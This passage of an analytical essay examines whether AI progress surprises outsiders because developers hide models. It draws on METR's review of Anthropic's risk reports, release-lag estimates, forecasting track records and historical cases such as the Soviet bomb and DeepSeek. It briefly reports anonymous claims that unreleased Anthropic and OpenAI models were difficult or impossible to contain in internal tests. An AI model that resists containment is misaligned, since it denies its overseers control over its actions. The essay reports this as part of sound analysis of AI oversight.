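If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, part of the later rise is just the scores catching up with the models, and 1.4 is nearer the truth. A small error would be enough. Suppose that Anthropic's models in October 2025 were really $x$ points better than their scores. The pace over the 19 months (1.58 years) before that date was then faster than 15 points a year, and the pace over the following year was slower than 29. The ratio falls to 1.4 when

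$$\frac{29 - x}{15 + x/1.58} = 1.4$$

which gives $x \approx 4.2$. An error of about four points in late 2025 would account for the whole difference, because it makes the early slope too shallow and the later one too steep. That is about the margin of error on a single model's score, although several models from that time would have to be off in the same direction.

Really slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would have much the same effect. The company's models would then have improved twice as fast partly because they were catching up with other companies' models, as some analysts suspected when they converted Mythos Preview's score to the public index.

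If competitors instead tune their models to the benchmarks more heavily, their scores overstate their abilities, and 1.4 may be too low. An overstatement that keeps growing lowers the ratio, even if it grows at a steady rate. If tuning added 5 points a year both before and after October 2025, true slopes of 15 and 29 points a year would appear as 20 and 34, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. A constant overstatement would not affect the ratio, because it raises the whole line without changing its slope.

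New tests that no developer could have prepared for would help decide between the two readings. If competitors' scores drop on such tests and Anthropic's don't, tuning is the better explanation. Until someone runs that comparison, 1.9 is the estimate for Anthropic, and 1.4 is the safer figure for the best models from any developer.

### One risk report in two versions

METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered models that existed on 15 July. The public version estimated that AI sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed further gains.

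The private version, which METR also read, left open the possibility that the figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording agreed with its best guess. But that wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would be true whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.95. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

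The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches a threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did at the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have reached that second conclusion.

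In mid-August, the public read that research had not yet doubled in speed. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, using the same evidence as any other reader of METR's report.

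Anthropic's August statement may even have stayed true into the autumn, if it is read as covering only AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's overall doubling with its estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and calculated a speed-up from AI by a factor of about 1.7.

Private documents do not always give reviewers enough evidence to judge a model's risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report with the help of non-public material. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model after release and by the absence of any public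 report since then that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

Releasing the model thus gave the company evidence it did not already have. A model used only inside the company produces much less of this evidence, because far fewer people try it on far fewer problems. A long delay before release keeps outsiders ignorant, and it can also leave insiders knowing less about how their model behaves in ordinary use.

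### The gap in points and in months

Brinton estimates from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 AECI points ahead of its best public one between February and September 2026. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, that gap equals about 4.4 months of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, it equals about 2.3 months. The 2.3-month figure is the better estimate of how far the public models lagged, because the internal models were improving at the faster rate during those months. Someone who still assumed the old trend would have thought the internal models were 4.4 months ahead. METR's own slopes of 15 and 29 points a year give 4.0 and 2.1 months.

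The gap opens whenever staff get a new model and closes when the public gets it, so it was not a steady 5 points. If each model is 7 points better than the last, staff get a new one every 14 weeks, and the public gets it 10 weeks later, then staff are 7 points ahead for 10 weeks out of every 14 and level with the public for the other 4. The average gap is 5 points. In this example, models improve by 26 points a year, close to 1.9 times the old slope, and the 10-week lag is the same 2.3 months.

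Buck and Anders, who wrote after the announcement of Mythos Preview, say that AI companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after training and testing them. Brinton's figure does not flatly contradict this, because ten weeks is not long and includes some testing time, which Buck and Anders exclude. But a lag of only two or three weeks would not fit the figure. In the example, a three-week lag would produce an average gap of 1.5 points instead of 5. Short lags on released models could be consistent with a 5-point average only if Anthropic also had better models that it did not release, and METR's list shows that it had some.

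The estimate is rough because the margin of error on one model's AECI score is nearly as large as the gap, though averaging over several models helps. The estimate also covers only one company, since no other developer has given an evaluator comparable dates and scores. The last models in METR's assessment show a gap of similar size. Model 4 scored 4.1 points above Opus 5.5, or about seven weeks of progress at the faster pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published. If that was Model 4 under its public name, the gap closed within days of METR's publication.

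The estimate also helps in judging the jump at Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had used its earlier models internally for 4.4 months before release, dating every model from its first internal use would cut Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend from 5.8 points to about 2.4. With a delay of 2.3 months, the lead would still be 4.8 points. A delay of six and a half months would erase it. Brinton's average makes so long a delay look unlikely but cannot rule it out, because it covers the months after February 2026 rather than the models that set the old trend.

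Three weeks after METR's assessment, the news site Axios reported a much wider gap. Its report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. According to the report, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

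The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Some people might consider a gap of 5 points enormous and others ordinary, since the public record score on Epoch AI's index rose by about that much in November. The report also gives examples that outsiders can judge for themselves. In one, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years, using a research version of Claude that was unavailable to the public. In another, an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. The public could learn something about the companies' internal models from these results, but had no access to the models and no score to place on a trend line.

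The two accounts may also describe different moments. METR's access ended on 29 October, and Mills published on 24 November. At 29 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 2 points in between, too little to turn an ordinary gap into a vast one. The accounts are easier to reconcile if a new model arrived in those weeks, or if the AECI misses some of what alarmed the staff. The second explanation is plausible because METR itself noted that benchmarks are saturating, and because an index of test scores does not measure how hard a model is to control.

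Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. If so, the release lag cannot explain their surprise, because they had access to the models. Their surprise is some evidence of a technical jump or faster progress, though even people with full access to a model may have expected too little of it.

Both companies gave reasons to expect longer delays. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Holding back a finished model widens the gap between what a company has built and what the public can see, but delaying training does not, because it also slows the company's internal progress.

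Companies often use new models to advance their own AI research before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop.

### What insiders know

Someone who joins an AI company does not learn everything that outsiders are missing. To estimate how much they would learn, Buck and Anders imagined a crystal ball that shows what a well-connected outsider will know some months from now, and asked how many months ahead it would have to show to be as useful as an employee's private information. Their median guess was 2.5 months. Company staff they asked gave similar answers, but nobody has run a proper survey.

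This number is close to the 2.3 months from Brinton's estimate, but the two do not confirm each other. One is a guess at how useful information is to a particular safety researcher, who already hears rumours and talks to company staff all the time. An ordinary newspaper reader would gain much more from the same access. The other measures only how capable the models are. Buck and Anders rank that knowledge second, after knowing how companies train models to behave safely, what goes wrong when they do, and how they respond to evidence of trouble. A developer could release every model on the day it was finished and still disclose none of this safety information.

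They rank algorithms last, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind and reveal much about how training works. But Anthropic and OpenAI both knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Outsiders with that knowledge could have predicted progress better. OpenAI was also secretive about training models to reason at length, reportedly because it mistakenly believed its competitors already knew how.

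That mistake shows how little a company may know about its rivals. Employees learn only some of their own company's secrets, because companies divide information between teams. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee has more than half of the information that a chief executive has and an outside researcher lacks. Employees depend on announcements and gossip for news of other companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was much better on release than most people expected, including staff at American laboratories.

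Outsiders reacted very differently to the private information revealed in METR's November findings. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. They moved their forecasts forward sharply and named METR's report as the biggest single reason. Mowshowitz was hardly surprised, because people at the laboratories had been saying publicly for some time that their private information was alarming. Both had access to the same public material, so the delay alone cannot explain their different reactions.

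Buck and Anders expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term because competition pushes companies to release models sooner, and OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They thought this would reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead because its models were speeding up its own research. Such a company would be under less pressure to release anything, gossip might stop, and being two months behind would mean missing far more progress. METR's assessment and the Axios report suggest that parts of this have begun. Anthropic's research is getting faster, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are holding models back, but neither is far enough ahead to ignore the other. In November, OpenAI matched Anthropic's record score on Epoch AI's index within about a week.

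## What forecasting errors reveal about surprise

If AI progress surprises outsiders mainly because developers hide it, people closer to the laboratories should forecast it better. Recent forecasts roughly follow that pattern, but access to information is only one possible reason, and some of the worst forecasting errors came from people who worked on the models themselves.

### Who underestimated progress, and by how much

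In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. (Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).) AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

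Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The score came more than three years earlier than forecast, and release lags of a few months are too short to explain that. Knowing about a secret training method could have given forecasters reason to expect faster progress, but by August 2025 the public had been using reasoning models for eleven months.

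Todd blames the forecasting errors on two mistakes in reading public data. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. Correcting these mistakes required no inside information, and Todd's forecasts improved afterwards.

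### The Olympiad forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in fields such as AI and climate. Four questions concerned AI benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

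| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. The model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as human contestants, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI did not enter officially, so it hired three former medallists to grade each proof, and they agreed on every one. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind model had reached the same standard, with its solutions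 graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but this may reflect optimism about their own field more than knowledge of it. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. People who expect fast progress in their own field will look well informed only when the field moves fast.

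Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

### Optimism and self-selection

The same problem affects Todd's comparison. Company leaders were the most optimistic group during a period of unusually fast progress, so they would have scored well even if they had no inside knowledge. They also have a reason to promise a lot, because they need to raise money and recruit staff. Only a period of slow progress could show whether they adjust their forecasts to what they see inside their companies.

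Some outsiders also made bold forecasts that held up well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts the figure at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, but he could not have learned there about models built later.

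People with similar access also disagreed widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median forecasts for a test of hard programming problems were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

A fairer test would separate short-term forecasts from long-term ones. If insiders forecast better because they know about unreleased models, their advantage should be largest on questions about the next few months, before those models come out, and much smaller on questions about three years ahead.

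### OpenAI's o3 and the press

OpenAI's o3 model had public record scores when it was announced on 20 December 2024, but Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, found that many mainstream news sites still had not mentioned it weeks later. Around the time of the announcement, headlines in the *Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and the *New York Times* suggested that AI was slowing down.

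Those headlines had some basis. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had suggested in November that making models larger no longer brought proportional gains. But o3 had improved by reasoning for longer instead, so Sutskever could be right about size while AI kept improving quickly. Lovely argues that most people couldn't see the improvement because they don't do graduate-level science, and the chatbots they used still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

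Lovely's essay gives examples rather than a count of articles. The announcement also came just before Christmas, journalists could not try the model, and the version OpenAI eventually released scored lower. Even so, a reader who relied on those newspapers would have missed published results that pointed to much faster progress.

Other people did use them. Around the same time, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. The survey listed the best FrontierMath score as 2% before o3 and 24% after it. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The forecasts were also nearly right on a test of machine learning research, somewhat too high on one programming benchmark, and too low on benchmarks of computer use and hacking.

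These forecasters were far from typical. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success shows that public information was enough to forecast most benchmarks well a year ahead, at least for people inclined to take that information seriously.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. A correct starting figure would therefore have removed only about $3 billion of the $14 billion error, and the rest came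 from faster growth than they expected.

### Researchers in laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can help to build better AI. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample is small and not random.

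Most participants at leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with original ideas. Participants said their colleagues tended to share their views.

Better information may explain part of this divide. One participant said that people inside the laboratories had seen how fast models improved and remembered earlier objections that proved false. But participants also said that strong believers in AI leave universities to join the companies. Academics risk ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, while companies need to impress investors. These influences would produce a divide even if both groups had the same information.

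One company researcher planned around METR's public chart of time horizons, assuming a doubling every four months. The researcher guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, or spring 2027. METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours for public models suggests that this forecast was slightly too slow. At least for this question, the researcher used the same evidence as outsiders.

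Inside information can also make AI look less capable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Everyday research is messier than benchmark tasks, so the two kinds of figure don't measure the same thing. But an employee who watches models struggle with everyday research may have reason to expect less than an outsider who sees only test scores.

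Many interviewees expected that the public would no longer see the best systems. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of all 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use.

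The most common reasons interviewees gave for holding models back were that a release would help competitors (12 interviews) and that companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research (10). Security came up in six. But participants in 10 interviews thought companies needed customers' money too badly to hold models back. A year later, Mills reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Their main reason was safety, which few of the interviewees had stressed.

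### Surprised insiders

Surprise inside a laboratory is better evidence of a technical jump than surprise outside it. The best documented case is the Olympiad result. Noam Brown, who worked on the project, wrote that it surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown recalls that about two months before the contest he offered a colleague a bet. The colleague saw "really no chance" of gold and would have accepted odds that implied a probability below one third. A public prediction market stood at about 40% shortly before OpenAI announced its result, so the colleague seems to have been more doubtful than the bettors there. When Alexander Wei, who led the work, joined OpenAI, he thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely. In 2021 he had predicted that AI would score only 30% on MATH by July 2025, according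 to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

The team's ideas started to come together about six months before the contest, and the final push took about two months. OpenAI announced the result within days, so the public learned of it soon after most of the staff did. This timeline points to a real and rapid advance, due to new methods for training models on answers that are hard to check. But Google DeepMind reached the same standard at the same contest, which suggests that the field was close to it. A model can also cross the threshold for a gold medal by solving one more problem.

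Almost everyone's forecasts were further off for unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Soon after the Olympiad, Wei called these problems "still very far away".

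Wei reasoned from how long people need to solve such problems. An Olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half, while a Millennium problem takes tens or hundreds of thousands of hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 100,000 hours takes about 16 doublings, which at four months each would take more than five years, until late 2030.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI system proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Someone who had correctly expected time horizons to keep doubling every four months would still have predicted this proof about four years too late. Either AI's mathematical ability jumped, or human working time is a poor guide to how hard a mathematical problem is for AI.

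OpenAI's account at least partly supports a jump in capability. Willison (2026) quotes the company crediting a "step change in performance of our internal model". The staff who made that comparison had access to the earlier internal models, so they were not mistaking a late release for a jump. They also seem not to have known that the model could solve such a problem until they tried it, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The system found the proof in about 88 hours.

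OpenAI's proof is weaker evidence of a jump in the model itself if earlier work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic contributed to it. The two had been working on related problems for almost a year with the help of AI tools, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its attempt after learning about their work. He asked whether its model had trained on drafts they had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training.

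Liberty describes how OpenAI brought product plans forward once its staff had Astra. This is a smaller sign of insider surprise, because the planners had probably expected less from the model.

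## Surprises from secretive rivals

Forecasters can regularly correct their estimates of a developer that releases models, but they may go years without a chance to do so for a rival working in secret. The limit on how much a shorter release lag can explain therefore doesn't apply to the rival. When an event reveals the rival's position, the surprise is as large as observers' error about it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

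In October 1946, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could have one before 1953. From the summer of 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated both dates on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates through declassified reports and finds that they became more precise but less accurate.

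The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that October that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, but the committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953 (Burr, 2009). Mid-1953 is the fairer measure, because Hillenkoetter (1948), in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had told President Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". By that measure, the analysts were wrong by almost four years.

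The Soviet project had moved at about the same speed as the American one. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts had counted from a date six months too late, but most of their error came from assuming that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans.

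Western analysts assumed this because the Soviet Union seemed to be short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's richest ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

The analysts had indirect evidence of a larger uranium supply. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. In January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only three to five tons of such calcium a year. The analysts worked out that this much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they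 thought the Soviets had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, which would have run out in less than four years at 60 tons a month.

The analysts trusted the old surveys over evidence of recent shipments. Steury suggests that this was partly because most of them were scientists, who may not have been used to evidence from informants. In July 1948 they accepted that the Soviets had more uranium than they had thought, and they raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would build, but they did not change the date they expected for the first one. A year later, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department mentioned in a cover note that there was definite proof of a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs of a finished plutonium plant, but the earliest date forecast for a Soviet bomb was still mid-1950.

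Other evidence really was hidden. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which Burr estimates saved the Soviets a year or two. Until at least 1950, the CIA's analysts did not believe that the spying had helped the Soviet program.

The Soviets did not announce their test. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it on 3 September 1949, as part of a detection network that had begun routine operation only that spring. Without that network, American analysts might have gone on expecting the first Soviet bomb in 1953. The news still travelled slowly inside the government. An Air Force office had concluded by 19 September that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, but on 20 September the CIA's analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

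The test ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs without advancing the world's best bomb technology, which the Americans already had. Some officials then overestimated the Soviets. In October, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. But the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

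### Sputnik

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, American officials had a much better estimate of Soviet capabilities than the public did. Many Americans panicked, and the press accused the CIA of failing to anticipate the launch.

The Soviets had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the press that a launch would come "in the next few months". An American who followed these statements would have had good reason to expect a Soviet satellite, so the public was surprised mostly because people had ignored this information.

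*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that, before Sputnik, the CIA had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in looking well prepared, but the article also quotes less flattering agency reviews. According to one, analysts had said the Soviets could launch in 1957 but had not predicted that they would. According to another, the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. As late as 30 September, a CIA report left the impression that no launch was near.

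Intelligence officers use *strategic warning* to mean knowledge that something is coming, and *tactical warning* to mean knowledge of when. The CIA gave President Eisenhower strategic warning but very little tactical warning.

The public also misjudged the American program. Eisenhower had chosen a satellite project called Vanguard, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles and did not think being first mattered much. The Soviet Union's earlier launch was therefore poor evidence that its rockets were far ahead. Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy planes suggesting that the Soviet lead in long-range missiles was small, but he kept this reassuring evidence secret.

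In late August, before Sputnik, the Soviets said they had flown an intercontinental missile (the R-7, one of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' study), and the CIA told Congress that it could neither confirm nor deny this. Sputnik then gave officials strong evidence that Soviet rockets were powerful enough for such a missile, but it did not show that they could hit a target.

### China's 7-nanometre chips

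Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed chips. From December 2020, the United States restricted exports to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to stop it making chips at 10 nanometres or below. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, and perhaps a year earlier, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

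Outsiders learned of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology in the summer of 2022 from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart. The firm reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have used the technology in a processor for mining cryptocurrency. The most advanced SMIC process the firm had seen before was 14 nanometres, so Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, called this "a big jump in technology". He added that SMIC had been working on 7 nanometres for many years. The jump was partly due to which products TechInsights had examined.

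Engineers already knew that 7-nanometre chips could be made without the newest chipmaking machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light and which China could not buy. Older machines can print equally fine patterns by exposing the same chip several times, and TSMC of Taiwan had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips that way by 2018. China's SMIC could legally buy most of the other equipment, because factories use nearly the same tools for 14-nanometre chips.

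The political shock came more than a year after the TechInsights report. On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone, and TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip inside it. At a US House of Representatives hearing in September, Raimondo said the news had upset her, but the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". In *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, the trade journalist van Gerven wrote that SMIC's ability should not have surprised anyone.

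Still, observers learned more from the phone than from the mining chip. Phone processors are harder to manufacture because they need dense memory, and SMIC made this one with an improved process it had been developing since at least early 2020. Huawei also expected to put the new chips in about 20 million phones in 2023, a far larger market than cryptocurrency miners, which suggested that SMIC could now make the chips in quantity.

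Observers disagreed about how well it could do so. The main unknown was the *yield*, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, which observers can't learn by taking a finished chip apart. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* warned that the yield might be as low as 15%, which would make the chips very expensive. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the yield was good. They relied on remarks from contacts in China, how clean the chip's structures looked, and how little performance varied between phones, but admitted that none of this was conclusive.

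Patel and colleagues also expected a true 5-nanometre chip from Huawei and SMIC in 2025 or 2026. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published before Huawei's 2026 chips came out, described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres. That suggests the most alarmed observers of 2023 overestimated how quickly SMIC would advance beyond 7 nanometres, even if they were right about the yield.

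### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called V3 in December 2024, with a paper that put the cost of training it at about $6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later, on 27 January, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, reducing its market value by roughly $600 billion. Many investors had concluded that a small Chinese company could do for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions.

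In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that month, Amodei argued that people were comparing the wrong numbers. The $6 million covered training one model, not the research behind it or the chips DeepSeek owned, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, had cost "a few $10M's", not billions.

Amodei then compared V3 with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year. He also judged that V3 was worse than the best American models of a year earlier by an amount worth another factor of two. If an American model cost $C$ to train and costs fall by a factor of $k$ over the year, a model like V3 should cost

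$$\frac{C}{2k}$$

With $k = 4$, that is an eighth of the American cost. V3 would then be cheaper than the trend implied only if the American model had cost more than $48 million. Amodei would not give the exact figure for Sonnet, but he concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

The conclusion is sensitive to his two guesses. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated a yearly factor of only 1.68 from better algorithms. At that rate, V3 would beat the trend if the American model had cost more than about $20 million. Amodei has good reasons to prefer a higher factor, because the old figure left out hardware improvements and progress has probably sped up since. But V3 may also have been better than he assumed. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives it a combined score of 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the two were really equal, his factor of two for V3's lower quality would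 no longer apply, and the threshold at his higher yearly factor would fall to $24 million. V3 would then be about four months ahead of the trend if the American model had cost $40 million.

Amodei also had a stake, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter limits on chip exports to China. Even so, reasonable estimates differ by months. If V3 had matched a model from a year earlier that cost $1 billion, it would have been more than two and a half years ahead of the trend.

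DeepSeek had surprised the industry with the release of V3, a month before it surprised the market. Amodei says that Anthropic noticed V3 at the time and thought it more impressive than R1. R1 mostly reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1, which had been public since September. Few companies had spent much on training models to reason, so any company with a good ordinary model could make large gains cheaply. Amodei suspects that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not.

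Both releases contained real news. Amodei concedes that a Chinese company had led the way down the cost curve for the first time. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, credits DeepSeek with genuine technical breakthroughs, though Allen also told Congress that the company "did not come out of nowhere". A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum copy of Amodei's essay, objected that it had passed over R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason without first studying worked examples. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles considered R1-Zero more important than R1. Whether R1-Zero was a leap depends on whether American laboratories already knew that the method worked, and they had not published enough for outsiders to tell.

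### How visible Chinese AI is now

Most of the leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so outsiders can download them and estimate China's position much better than the CIA could estimate the Soviet Union's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind.

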